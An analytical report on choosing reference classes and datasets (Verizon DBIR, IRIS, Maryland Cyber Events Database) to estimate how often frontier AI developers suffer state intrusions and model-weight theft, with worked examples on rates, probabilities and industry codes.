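# Choosing a reference class of firms for estimating how often AI developers are breached

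## Breach base rates and the reference class problem

A base rate is how often an event happens in a group, called the reference class, before considering what is special about any particular member. Life insurers start from base rates of death, and security analysts start from base rates of breaches. For the companies that build the most advanced AI, the estimated breach rate depends largely on which reference class is chosen, because these companies have too little history of their own to correct for a bad choice.

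A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, which is a document on how the company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. That count is a fair rough guide to the small number of frontier developers.

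A state intrusion is a successful break-in to a firm's systems by a government or someone acting on its behalf. At a frontier developer, the obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. An intruder could also take source code, training methods, unreleased research or customers' data.

Analysts count exposure in firm-years, where one firm-year is one firm observed for one year. A dozen developers observed for five years make 60 firm-years. If each developer had a 5% chance of a state intrusion every year, we would expect about three intrusions over the whole period. At 1%, there would most likely be one or none. Fewer still would be detected, traced to a government and made public. Two or three events are too few to give a dependable rate, so analysts borrow a rate from firms that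 seem similar, which requires them to define similarity.

### Rate, probability and share

People often confuse three numbers that are all called "risk". A rate is the number of events per firm-year. A probability, as used here, is the chance that a firm suffers at least one event in a stated period. A share is the fraction of all recorded events that are of one kind.

Suppose a hypothetical sector has 200 firms observed for five years, or 1,000 firm-years. The firms suffer 80 breaches, and spies carry out 12 of them. The breach rate is 80/1,000, or 0.08 per firm-year, and the espionage share of breaches is 12/80, or 15%. The rate of espionage breaches is 12/1,000, or 0.012 per firm-year, which equals the breach rate times the espionage share.

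To convert the annual rate into a probability, we can divide the year into n short slices and assume that a breach occurs in each with probability rate/n, regardless of what happens in the others. The chance of a year without a breach is then (1 − rate/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rate) as the slices get shorter, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − e^(−rate). For a rate of 0.08, this is 7.7%, almost the same as the rate. The difference matters more when the rate is high or the period is long. An average of two breaches a year means an 86% chance of at least one, and over five years the invented firm would average 0.4 breaches and have a 33% chance of at least one. A clean record would also prove little, because at 0.02 state intrusions per firm-year, there is a 30% chance that 60 firm-years contain none.

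All of this assumes that breaches are independent, but they may not be. An intruder who got in once may come back through the same vulnerability. Suppose the 80 breaches came in pairs, two at the same firm in the same year. The rate would still be 0.08, but only 40 of the 1,000 firm-years would contain a breach, so the true probability would be 4%, about half of what the formula gives.

A probability also needs a time period. In an appendix to Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), the security firm HALOCK Security Labs and the non-profit Center for Internet Security give "12% probability in a year" as an example of the proper way to state one. Their own score for ranking safeguards has no time frame. They assume that some incident will occur and rate how strongly to expect it to involve a given type of asset.

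Shares of breaches cause the worst confusion. People usually find them in the latest edition of the same annual study, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), or DBIR, which the American telecoms company builds from incidents that almost a hundred contributors supply. Ransomware figured in 48% of that edition's breaches. In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take this for a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The figure covers only cases in which the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, a contributor had a record of it and the record met the quality criteria. Firms that blocked every attack are missing from the incident data, so the DBIR has no total of firm-years to divide by.

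The recording probability is the chance that someone detects a real breach, codes it correctly and enters it in a given dataset. It probably varies by kind of breach. Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to reach its data than publicly disclosed ones, and that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples of it are plentiful.

Three invented sectors show what a share can hide. Each has 1,000 firm-years, and the first is the sector from the example above.

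| Sector | Breaches | Espionage breaches | Breach rate | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Espionage share | Espionage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 0.080 | 7.7% | 15% | 0.012 |
| B | 20 | 3 | 0.020 | 2.0% | 15% | 0.003 |
| C | 160 | 12 | 0.160 | 14.8% | 7.5% | 0.012 |

Espionage accounts for the same share of breaches in A and B, but spies break into firms in A four times as often. C is A after a wave of ransomware, which adds 80 criminal breaches and halves the espionage share without changing how often spies break in. Reading the share as a rate of espionage would wrongly suggest that the rate is the same in A and B, and that it is half as high in C as in A.

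### Incidents, breaches and industry codes

Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data, so potential exposure alone doesn't count. A flood of junk traffic that knocks a website offline is therefore usually an incident but not a breach. Sectors can rank differently depending on whether one counts incidents or breaches. In the 2026 data, finance has more incidents than manufacturing (3,809 against 3,627) but fewer than half as many breaches (1,300 against 2,713).

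Copying a developer's model weights would count as a breach if someone confirmed it. A state intrusion would count only as an incident if the government altered a model, or stayed in the network without anyone establishing that data had left. In its chronicle of 2025, Verizon lists a breach outside AI in which a state actor gained long-term access to the development environment of F5, a maker of networking products, and took source code and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

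Verizon sorts victims by industry using the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), whose codes range from two digits for a broad sector, such as 52 for finance and insurance, to six for a narrow industry. Verizon usually works at the two-digit level. It cautions that sectors differ in reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size, so a gap between two sectors may be unrelated to how often intruders succeed.

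### One firm, many classes

An industry code is only one way to classify a firm. A frontier developer may also be a large employer, an owner of technology that rival governments want, and a supplier to its own government. Each description puts it in a different class with a different breach rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a version of an old puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend and only ten of them paid. Of the ten Boy Scouts present, nine paid; of the three Canadians, two did. Alfred is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% going by the crowd, 10% going by the Scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. He is the only Canadian Scout there, so the class that fits him best has no record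 to consult. (As it happens, the numbers give Alfred away. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, and so the one man in both groups must have paid. With eleven payers the puzzle works.)

The standard advice comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn restates it as the principle that one should rely on the most specific class for which one has a warranted and reasonably precise frequency. A good breach rate for large software firms is therefore better than one for all software firms, which is better than one for all companies.

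That works when one class contains the other, but it gives no ranking when the classes only overlap. Suppose 3% of software firms and 10% of defense suppliers are breached in a year, and nobody has data on software firms that supply defense. Reichenbach held that no inference follows and that the only option is to collect data on the overlap. Thorn disagrees and derives an answer from the two known frequencies. But his formula treats 50% as neutral, so 3% and 10% combine to about 0.3%. This is lower than either rate, which is odd when belonging to each class is a reason to worry about a breach.

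Treating the probability of a breach as a degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem. The problem was long considered a defect, often a fatal one, of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argued that versions of the rival interpretations have it as well: the classical view, which counts equally possible cases; the logical view, on which probability measures how far evidence supports a claim; the propensity view, which makes probability a physical tendency; and the subjectivist view, on which it is a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) adds that calling a probability a credence leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain it. For a breach estimate, those considerations are mostly the histories of other firms,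 so the analyst still has to choose which firms to use.

### Resemblance against sample size

Using everything known about the firm to define its reference class leaves a class of one, which supports no statistical inference, as Cheng (2009) points out in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*. Roth and Tolbert make the same point about life insurance. If the insurer requires everyone in the class to match the customer in every way, the class is empty, so the insurer has to include people who differ from the customer, and there are many ways to choose them.

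The DBIR shows how quickly the number of recorded breaches falls as the reference class narrows. The 2026 edition covers 22,625 breaches, of which 1,099 are in the information sector (NAICS 51). Only 59 of those are at organisations that Verizon could identify as having more than 1,000 employees, though it did not know the organisation's size for 838. If spies were behind 15% of the breaches in each group, the margin of sampling error would be about half a percentage point for the full set, two points for the sector and nine for the large firms. Restricting the class further, say to large firms that train AI models, might leave only a handful of breaches. Verizon does not analyse groups with fewer than five cases or give percentages for groups with fewer than 30.

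Cheng compares a class that is too narrow to an overfitted statistical model, which treats random noise as a pattern, and one that is too broad to an underfitted model, which leaves out information in the data. Suppose the firm of interest has a true but unknown breach rate of 0.05 per firm-year. A broad class has 20,000 firm-years of data and a rate of 0.02, so its random error is only about 0.001, but its estimate is too low by 0.03. A narrow class of more similar firms has a true rate of 0.045. With 100 firm-years of data, the narrow class has a typical error (the square root of the squared mismatch plus the squared random error) of about 0.022, which makes it more accurate than the broad class. With only 30 firm-years, its error grows to 0.039 and the broad class is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at about 50 firm-years.

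The analyst can estimate the random error from the data, but not the mismatch between the class's breach rate and that of the firm of interest, because the firm's rate is what the analyst is trying to estimate. Published margins of error cover only the random error, so they make broad classes look more accurate than they are.

Cheng, a law professor, thinks courts can choose between reference classes using model selection criteria, which are scores that balance a model's fit against its complexity. He limits the claim to courts, where each side proposes a class and the jury needs only the better of the two. Nobody has found a way to identify the single best class. Cheng expects litigants to pick classes that favor their side, and the same can happen in AI security. A developer that wants to spend less on protection and a critic who wants it to spend more can each find a respectable class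 that gives the number they want. But calculating Cheng's scores requires data on outcomes, and AI developers have supplied very little.

Roth and Tolbert offer a solution to the reference class problem when there are many predictions. If two models of hospital readmission disagree about many patients, those patients form a reference class of their own, and their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. A dozen AI developers are too few for this method. Estimating the probability of a breach at one of them is therefore a case that Roth and Tolbert leave unsolved, in which several reference classes are defensible for a single individual. An analyst who publishes such an estimate should name the class used and give the figures that other defensible classes would have produced.

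## Define the event, the firm and the number the model needs

An analyst usually needs a reference class to estimate a number missing from a risk model, and that number limits which classes are suitable. Other firms' histories can supply the yearly number of state intrusions per developer, but they usually can't supply the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because few firms record failed attempts. SaferAI, RAND and the *AI 2027* forecasters have each published a model or framework that covers attacks by states, but none contains a yearly breach rate for AI developers.

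### Models that multiply attackers, attempts and successes

SaferAI is a non-profit that works on managing the risks of AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, its researchers Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk as the product of three quantities: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks they split the frequency in two, so the expected harm in a year is

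number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), fills in this formula for nine kinds of attack. In all nine, people use AI to attack a target other than its developer, such as a small business, a bank or an electricity utility.

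The worked example is ransomware against firms with $10 million to $50 million in revenue. It assumes that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and a cost to the victim of about $0.8 million per success. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year. The 6.4% is the product of estimated success rates for each stage of the attack, such as 90% for collecting the victim's files and 80% for encrypting them.

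To calculate a breach rate, we also need the number of firms that could be victims. With A actors, m attempts per actor, a success probability p and N firms, the rate per firm-year is A × m × p / N. If there were 100,000 firms of this kind, the ten groups would cause about 0.0013 successful attacks per firm-year. SaferAI's formula omits N because it estimates total harm, not the risk to one firm.

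Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware figures against a published estimate of $813 million in ransom income for 2024. Scaling up the income of their ten groups to all ransomware gangs gave about $600 million a year. State espionage has no similar total because spies collect no ransoms.

In the scenario closest to weight theft, a top-tier state unit spies on a large aerospace and weapons contractor to get design files, source code and project timelines for missiles and aircraft. Murray and colleagues set the baseline for each scenario, meaning its values before attackers have useful AI, by taking historical frequencies from aggregate data or generalising from individual cases. An expert then reviews the result. Their historical example for espionage is Cloud Hopper, a campaign in which the hacking group APT10 broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and so gained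 access to many clients' networks. For state attackers, they estimate success by broad stage instead of by specific technique, because the techniques are often unknown. They show the full arithmetic for ransomware but not for espionage, so an analyst cannot take a breach rate for defense contractors from the paper and apply it to AI developers.

The espionage results also need care. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change the ransomware scenario, but Murray and colleagues used language models in the role of security experts for the other eight scenarios, including espionage. The estimated harm from espionage was lower with the AI available in October 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled spies. The models also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered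 the average.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post that summarises these models, objected to multiplying the factors, arguing that attackers make more attempts when attacks pay off and defenders spend more when they lose money. The modellers agreed that they treat all the factors as independent. They had not modelled the links between factors because experts would then have to estimate more numbers.

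The objection applies to theft from AI developers too. Suppose that in half of all years a developer looks hard to break into, and a state makes one attempt with a 1% chance of success. In the other half it looks easy, and the state makes nine attempts with a 9% chance each. The averages are five attempts and a 5% chance of success, which multiply to 0.25 successes a year. The true average is (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 0.41. A rate counted from actual breaches already includes this effect, which is a good reason to use one where it exists. But the rate also reflects the tools attackers had in the years it covers.

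GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, another model of misuse, breaks the risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. Willingness matters for weight theft as well, since a state that could break into a developer may choose not to. A breach rate combines capability and willingness, and the analyst cannot separate them afterwards.

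### Grades of attacker

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, dealt with the theft of weights itself in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It grades attacks by operational capacity, or OC, according to the resources behind them:

- OC1: amateurs with up to $1,000 and a few days.
- OC2: professional hackers looking for easy opportunities, with up to $10,000 and several weeks.
- OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders, with up to $1 million and several months.
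- OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions, with up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people.
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored how feasible each of 38 methods of attack is for each grade, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the likelihood that one operation can carry out the method against an average tech company with only basic security, and it accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead. The scores are useful for deciding which defenses a developer needs, but they aren't breach rates. A score of 4 doesn't mean twice the likelihood of a 2, and the scores don't account for how many operations a developer faces in a year. A developer with better than basic security would also be harder to attack than the scores imply.

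RAND comes closest to giving a frequency when it says that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. That figure is a capacity, and it covers every target a state might have. If a state ran 100 operations a year against 2,000 equally attractive organisations, each would face 0.05 attempts a year. If it aimed ten of the 100 at a dozen AI developers, each developer would face about 0.8 attempts a year. The analyst has to know the state's priorities to choose between such figures.

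RAND also gives a reason to think that any rate based on known cases is too low. Most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. For example, if only one in ten state intrusions enters a dataset, the true rate is ten times the recorded rate.

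### What the *AI 2027* forecast uses

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, adopts RAND's five grades and gives each company one security level for weights and another for secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt of the matching grade to steal its frontier weights in under two months. It reaches a given level for secrets if it has the same chance of keeping an attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most important kilobytes of research from the past month.

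These are again probabilities per attempt. A company that stops 95% of attempts and faces ten independent ones in a year has a 40% chance of losing its weights at least once. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. This is a judgment about how events would unfold, and Dean does not calculate a yearly rate from per-attempt probabilities.

Part of the support for it comes from a poll at an AI security workshop in November 2024, where 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. If "most likely" means at least even odds, this implies at least 0.14 thefts a year across all American developers (−ln 0.5 divided by 5.1 years), or at least 0.017 per firm-year if there are eight such developers. The poll is one of the few published opinions that we can convert into a rate per firm-year, but it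 surveyed a small group of people who were already interested in AI security.

Dean does use a reference class for insiders, the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. He assumes that about 0.5% of the leading American company's roughly 1,000 employees with access to its secrets are leaking them to the other side, which he says is roughly consistent with the proportion of spies in that group. At that rate, a group of 200 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one leaker. In a second poll, ten people put the chance at 51% on average for 200 top researchers on an American government project, even after screening. The two figures are close, but a secret wartime weapons program and a technology company differ in how they hire, what information staff can see and who wants that information.

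### Which inputs a sector rate can fill

In SaferAI's terms, a sector's breach rate is the number of actors, times the attempts per actor, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, divided by the number of firms. The rate can therefore replace all of these inputs together, but not any one of them alone.

Mixing them up can cause large errors. The invented sector A in the previous section had 0.012 espionage breaches per firm-year. An analyst might enter this as the probability that each attempt succeeds in a model where three state groups each make four attempts a year on a developer. The result would be 0.144 successes a year, 12 times the original rate.

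Sector data can't supply the other inputs. Data on losses cover costs such as recovery and lost business, but not the harm from a foreign government running a copied frontier model. An espionage rate is broader than a rate of state intrusions because it includes companies spying on each other. A sector rate also doesn't measure what happens after a break-in at a firm that holds model weights.

### From a foothold to the weights

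A state intrusion can be anything from control of one employee's laptop to the theft of a complete frontier model. The table uses invented numbers to show how far the rates of such events could differ. The last column covers a dozen developers observed for five years.

| Event | Chance, given the event above | Rate per firm-year | Expected number in 60 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state gains a foothold in the network | – | 0.200 | 12 |
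| It copies internal data | 50% | 0.100 | 6 |
| It reaches the systems that hold the weights | 20% | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| It copies the complete weights out | 25% | 0.005 | 0.3 |

The rate of footholds is 40 times the rate of weight theft. Two analysts could agree on every number in the table and still publish "breach rates" of 20% and 0.5%, because one counted footholds and the other counted weight theft. The rate of weight theft is also very sensitive to the three conditional chances. Doubling all three would raise it to 0.04, and halving them would lower it to about 0.0006, a 64-fold range.

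The probability for each step must apply to intruders who have completed the previous one. These intruders are probably more skilled than average, so a success rate for all intruders would understate how often they complete the next step. Murray and colleagues account for this by asking experts for the probability of each step given success in the one before.

Datasets start counting at different rows of the table. In Verizon's data, a foothold alone is at most an incident, not a breach. RAND counts an attack method as successful if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if the intruder needs other methods to get them. By that rule, gaining control of a random laptop with no useful permissions is a failure.

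Theft of research secrets does not fit neatly into the sequence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Companies can keep weights on a few secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can give it away in a conversation without anyone breaking into a computer. Experts in the study rated recruiting or exploiting people as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, including amateurs. Like RAND's first report, the framework covers the protection a company would need against a given attacker, not how often attacks happen.

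Stealing secrets also requires moving far less data than stealing weights. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights a month and calls this a difference of about a million times, though by his own figures it is about two billion. He thinks an attacker in December 2026 would have to move 2.5 terabytes a month to steal a frontier model in time. A company can look for transfers of that size or restrict the connections that make them possible, but neither would stop an employee from describing a training method to a friend.

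Other firms' breach histories can therefore help estimate rates for the first two events in the table, since most firms have networks and internal data. They are much less useful for the last two, which depend on how a particular developer stores its weights, who can access them and how fast data can leave its systems. An analyst estimating the rate of weight theft should borrow a rate for one of the first two events and estimate the remaining steps separately.

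The definition must also specify how to count one operation with several victims. If a state breaks into a supplier and uses that access to enter five developers' networks, as APT10 did with the clients of managed service providers, there are five intrusions but only one independent event. All five should count toward the average rate per firm, but treating them as independent would make the estimate look more certain than it is and understate the chance of several developers losing data in the same year.

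### An AI developer's industry code

Several codes in the 2022 edition of NAICS could describe a frontier AI developer.

| Code | Industry | Sector | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 513210 | Software publishers | 51, information | Selling applications built on its models |
| 518210 | Computing infrastructure providers, data processing, web hosting and related services | 51, information | Running models on servers for customers |
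| 541511 | Custom computer programming services | 54, professional, scientific and technical services | Building systems for particular clients |
| 541715 | Research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology | 54, professional, scientific and technical services | Developing new models and training methods |

All four are reasonable, and they are split evenly between two sectors. At the two-digit level that Verizon usually uses, a developer's breach could go into the information sector or professional services, depending on which activity the person coding it considers most important.

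Official records don't settle which industry an AI developer belongs to. Statistical agencies apply NAICS codes to establishments, which are usually single locations, according to their main activity, so a developer's data center and its research office can have different codes. No central agency gives each American company one official code for all purposes. When the federal government buys something, a contracting officer picks the code that best describes the purchase rather than the company, so the same company can have a research code on one contract and a software code on another.

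Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission use an older system, the Standard Industrial Classification. The Commission lists Alphabet and Meta under 7370, for computer programming and data processing services, Microsoft under 7372, for prepackaged software, and Amazon under 5961, for catalog and mail-order houses. Converting these codes to NAICS brings back the original ambiguity, because the older system's group 737 includes both custom programming, which NAICS puts in sector 54, and packaged software, which it puts in sector 51.

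Since no code is clearly right, an analyst should calculate the rate for both sectors. If the rates are similar, the choice matters little. If they differ, the gap is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty from classification, because both sectors consist mostly of firms that have never trained a frontier model.

### Laboratories inside larger groups

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also train models inside much larger businesses. A dataset may record a breach at one of these laboratories under the parent's name, industry and number of employees. It may also record a breach in an unrelated part of the group, such as shopping or advertising, under the same name, and an analyst could mistake it for a breach of the laboratory.

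RAND names Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. One of its sources is a 2010 article on intruders who had been able to alter Google's source code. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so the earlier intrusion counts as a breach of Google but not of DeepMind.

The choice of unit can change the rate greatly. For example, a hypothetical group might have 100,000 employees, 0.5 breaches a year and a laboratory with 2,000 employees. If breaches happen in proportion to staff, the laboratory has 0.01 a year, a fiftieth of the group's rate. But the laboratory may share login systems, networks and administrators with the rest of the group. If one in ten of the group's breaches gave intruders a way into the laboratory, it would face about 0.05 such breaches a year.

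The most useful unit is the set of systems through which an intruder could realistically reach the laboratory's research or weights, regardless of which company they belong to. This set is little more than the laboratory's own systems if the laboratory is well separated from its parent company, but it includes much of the parent if the laboratory relies on the parent's login system. A similar problem arises when an independent developer rents servers from a cloud company, because a dataset may record a break-in at the cloud company under that company's name and omit the developer.

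Being part of a large corporate group can also improve a developer's security. Dean guessed in 2025 that established companies such as Google might protect their frontier weights at security level 3, while OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2. Applying a parent company's breach rate to an independent developer, or the reverse, may therefore introduce error because the two differ in defenses as well as size.

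### Traits that a good class should share

Industry codes classify firms by what they sell, but spies care more about what a firm holds and how hard that is to get. An analyst can compare any proposed class with AI developers on seven traits. For each trait, the table shows whether the class's breach rate is likely to be too high or too low for AI developers if the class differs from them only on that trait.

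Firms with secrets that states want often spend more on security, so one trait can push a class's breach rate too high while the other pushes it too low, and the errors may partly cancel out. Better defense stops some intrusions and detects more of those that succeed, so a class of well-defended firms can have more recorded breaches than a class of careless ones, even if fewer intruders get in.

| Trait | What to compare | Likely error in the borrowed rate |
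|---|---|---|
| Valuable secrets | How much money or time a thief would save by copying them | Too low if the class has less worth stealing |
| State interest | Whether governments want what the firms hold | Too low for state intrusions if governments care less about the class |
| Size | Employees, offices and accounts | Too low if the firms are smaller than the developer, too high if they are larger |
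| Attack surface | Online services, suppliers and people with access | Too low if the class gives intruders fewer ways in |
| Strength of defense | The grade of attack that the firms can usually stop | Too high if the class has weaker defenses |
| Government ties | Contracts, security requirements and shared intelligence | Uncertain if the class has closer ties: too high if they attract spies, too low if government help keeps spies out |
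| Duty to disclose | Laws and contracts that make firms report breaches | Too low if the class has weaker duties, because fewer breaches enter the record |

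## Test the information and professional services sectors

Information (NAICS 51) is a better reference class for state intrusions than professional, scientific and technical services (NAICS 54), the other sector that an AI developer's industry codes point to. The information sector contains the software and cloud companies that AI developers most resemble, and its espionage share of breaches was at least twice that of professional services in each of the last three editions of the DBIR. The size of that share is much less certain than the ranking, because it went from 14% to 36% and then to 16% over those editions. None of the main datasets gives the number of espionage breaches per firm-year, which is what an analyst wants.

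### What four datasets record

An analyst could calculate that number from a dataset with narrow industry codes, a motive for each breach and a count of all the firms at risk, including those with no breach. Four datasets come closest. One is Verizon's *2026 DBIR*. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), or IRIS, draws mainly on public incidents and losses collected by the data company Zywave. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn) describes a collection of events taken from news reports and other public sources. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers claims on cyber insurance.

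| Dataset | Records | Industry code | Motive | Firms at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBIR, 2026 edition | 31,861 incidents, including 22,625 breaches | Usually two-digit NAICS | Financial, espionage, ideology and others | Not counted |
| IRIS, 2025 edition | More than 150,000 incidents | Two-digit NAICS | None published | Only firms with a recorded incident |
| Cyber Events Database 2.0 | 16,382 events since 2014 | Two-digit NAICS | Financial, espionage, sabotage, protest and others | Not counted |
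| Annual Cyber Claims Study | 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024 | Its own sector labels | Only criminal or non-criminal | None published |

The Maryland database looks the most promising for espionage. *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) defines a single espionage motive, which is accessing networks for intelligence or surveillance. This motive doesn't separate governments' spies from companies', although Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn suggest that it could when they list "political or industrial espionage" among the database's motives. To pick out states, an analyst has to use a different field, which records whether the attacker was a government, a criminal group, a hacktivist or something else.

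The database also includes the victims' names, so an analyst could look up every organisation with an event in sectors 51 and 54 and assign it a narrower code by hand, without waiting for the six-digit codes that Harry and colleagues plan to add. Another field records stolen intellectual property.

The drawback is that the database contains few state operations. Criminals account for 74.5% of events and hacktivists for 13.2%, so governments are known to be behind at most 12.3%, or about 2,000 events in 12 years across all sectors and countries. Harry and colleagues include an event only if it had an observable effect on an identifiable victim, so undetected spying in a developer's network would be missing. They acknowledge that concealed and classified events are probably underrepresented. They also take the attacker's identity from the source article without independently validating it.

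Trends in the database also need careful interpretation. In 2025 the team began searching news in more than 65 languages, and the American share of recorded events fell from 48.8% to 36.9%. The team thinks this reflects better coverage of other countries rather than a change in attacks. A field records which method found each event, so an analyst can separate the two periods.

Insurance claims are less useful here. NetDiligence attributes 98% of its claims to firms with revenue below $2 billion, but that figure must include the 32% of claims for which it doesn't know the firm's revenue. Among claims with known revenue, the proportion is about 97%. Professional services make up 18% of claims and technology 5%, but without the number of policies in each group, we can't tell whether professional services firms suffer more attacks or just buy more insurance. The study also has no category for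 espionage. A spy who quietly copies a training method may cause none of the costs that a policy covers, so the victim would have nothing to claim.

For these two sectors, then, the DBIR is the main source on motives and IRIS is the main source on probabilities.

### Espionage shares in the DBIR

The table combines figures from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) with figures from the 2024 and 2026 editions. Each edition covers the 12 months ending in October of the previous year. The "not financial" columns show 100% minus the share of breaches with a financial motive.

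| Edition | Information: breaches | Espionage | Not financial | Professional: breaches | Espionage | Not financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 602 | 14% | 13% | 1,314 | 6% | 5% |
| 2025 | 784 | 36% | 22% | 1,147 | 17% | 12% |
| 2026 | 1,099 | 16% | 16% | 2,558 | 5% | 4% |

In the 2023 edition, the information sector's espionage share was 8%, so an analyst who relied on a single edition could have used anything from 8% to 36%.

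Sampling error cannot explain a range this wide. If the shares covered all the breaches in the table, the 95% margin would be about three percentage points for the 36% share and two for the 16% share, much smaller than the 20-point fall. Changes in who contributes data are a more likely cause, and Verizon says they explain part of the 2025 rise in espionage across all sectors. The ratio between the two sectors' shares has been steadier than either share. The information sector's share was 2.3 times that of professional services in 2024, 2.1 times in 2025 and 3.2 times in 2026.

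#### Why the motives add up to more than 100%

In the 2025 edition, 78% of the information sector's breaches had a financial motive, 36% had an espionage motive and 1% had an ideological motive. These add up to 115% because Verizon can record more than one motive for the same breach. For example, if an intruder stole designs for a government and then demanded a ransom, the breach would count under both espionage and financial motives.

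Since 78% and 36% add up to 114%, at least 14% of the breaches must have had both financial and espionage motives, which is almost four in ten of the espionage breaches. The "not financial" columns leave out every breach with mixed motives, which lowers the information sector's 2025 peak from 36% to 22%. So a large part of the jump came from breaches with both motives.

Discarding these mixed cases would be a mistake, because governments steal money too. In the 2025 edition, about 28% of incidents involving state-sponsored attackers had a financial motive. The 2026 edition describes North Korean hackers stealing a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in a year. Such a theft is a state intrusion, but it isn't counted in the espionage share if money is the only motive recorded.

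#### Breaches with no known motive

In its methodology, Verizon treats unknown values as "unmeasured" and leaves them out of its sample sizes. The 16% for the information sector is therefore a share of the breaches with a known motive, which may number well below 1,099.

The 2024 healthcare figures show how much this can matter. Of the sector's 1,220 breaches, at least 568 involved an error, such as sending records to the wrong person. Yet Verizon gives a financial motive for 98%. People don't make these errors for profit, so the 98% can't refer to all 1,220 breaches. The calculation must leave out accidents as well as attacks of unknown motive.

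Verizon doesn't publish the number of breaches with a known motive in each sector. Suppose it knew the motive for 600 of the information sector's 1,099 breaches in 2026. Then the published 16% share for espionage would mean 96 breaches, or 9% of the total, rather than the 176 we get by multiplying 16% by 1,099. The other 499 would be accidents, which are never espionage, and unexplained attacks, some of which might be. An analyst who multiplies a rate for all breaches by the published share assumes that spies also caused 16% of those 499.

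#### Small firms and odd rankings

Firm size complicates the comparison between the two sectors. Verizon's 2026 data include 1,438 professional services breaches in which the victim's size is known, and 96% of those victims had no more than 1,000 employees. The same was true of 77% of victims in the 261 information sector breaches where size is known. Across all sectors, Verizon found a financial motive in 100% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses.

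If we take that literally, all the espionage happened at victims that were large or of unknown size. Ignoring unknown motives for now, professional services had about 128 espionage breaches among 1,178 such victims, or 11%, and the information sector had about 176 among 897, or 20%. The information sector's rate is then 1.8 times that of professional services, down from 3.2 times, so part of the original gap may come from the large number of small professional firms in the data.

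The 100% figure may be misleading. Verizon now collects records in bulk from ransomware gangs' activity and from public espionage campaigns. If the ransomware records usually include the victim's size and the espionage records usually don't, spies would appear never to target small firms.

The ranking of other sectors is another reason for caution. In 2026, the espionage share was 19% in retail, 20% in entertainment and 21% in education, all higher than in the information sector. Retailers probably don't hold more secrets that governments want than software companies do, so the shares must depend heavily on which campaigns Verizon's contributors recorded that year and how much ordinary crime they recorded.

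### Incident probabilities in IRIS

The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical firm in the information sector has an 8.4% chance of at least one security incident in the next 12 months. To get this figure, it divides its historical data into rolling 12-month windows and counts each organisation's incidents in each window. It then fits a statistical model in which the frequency of incidents can vary by sector, by revenue and over time.

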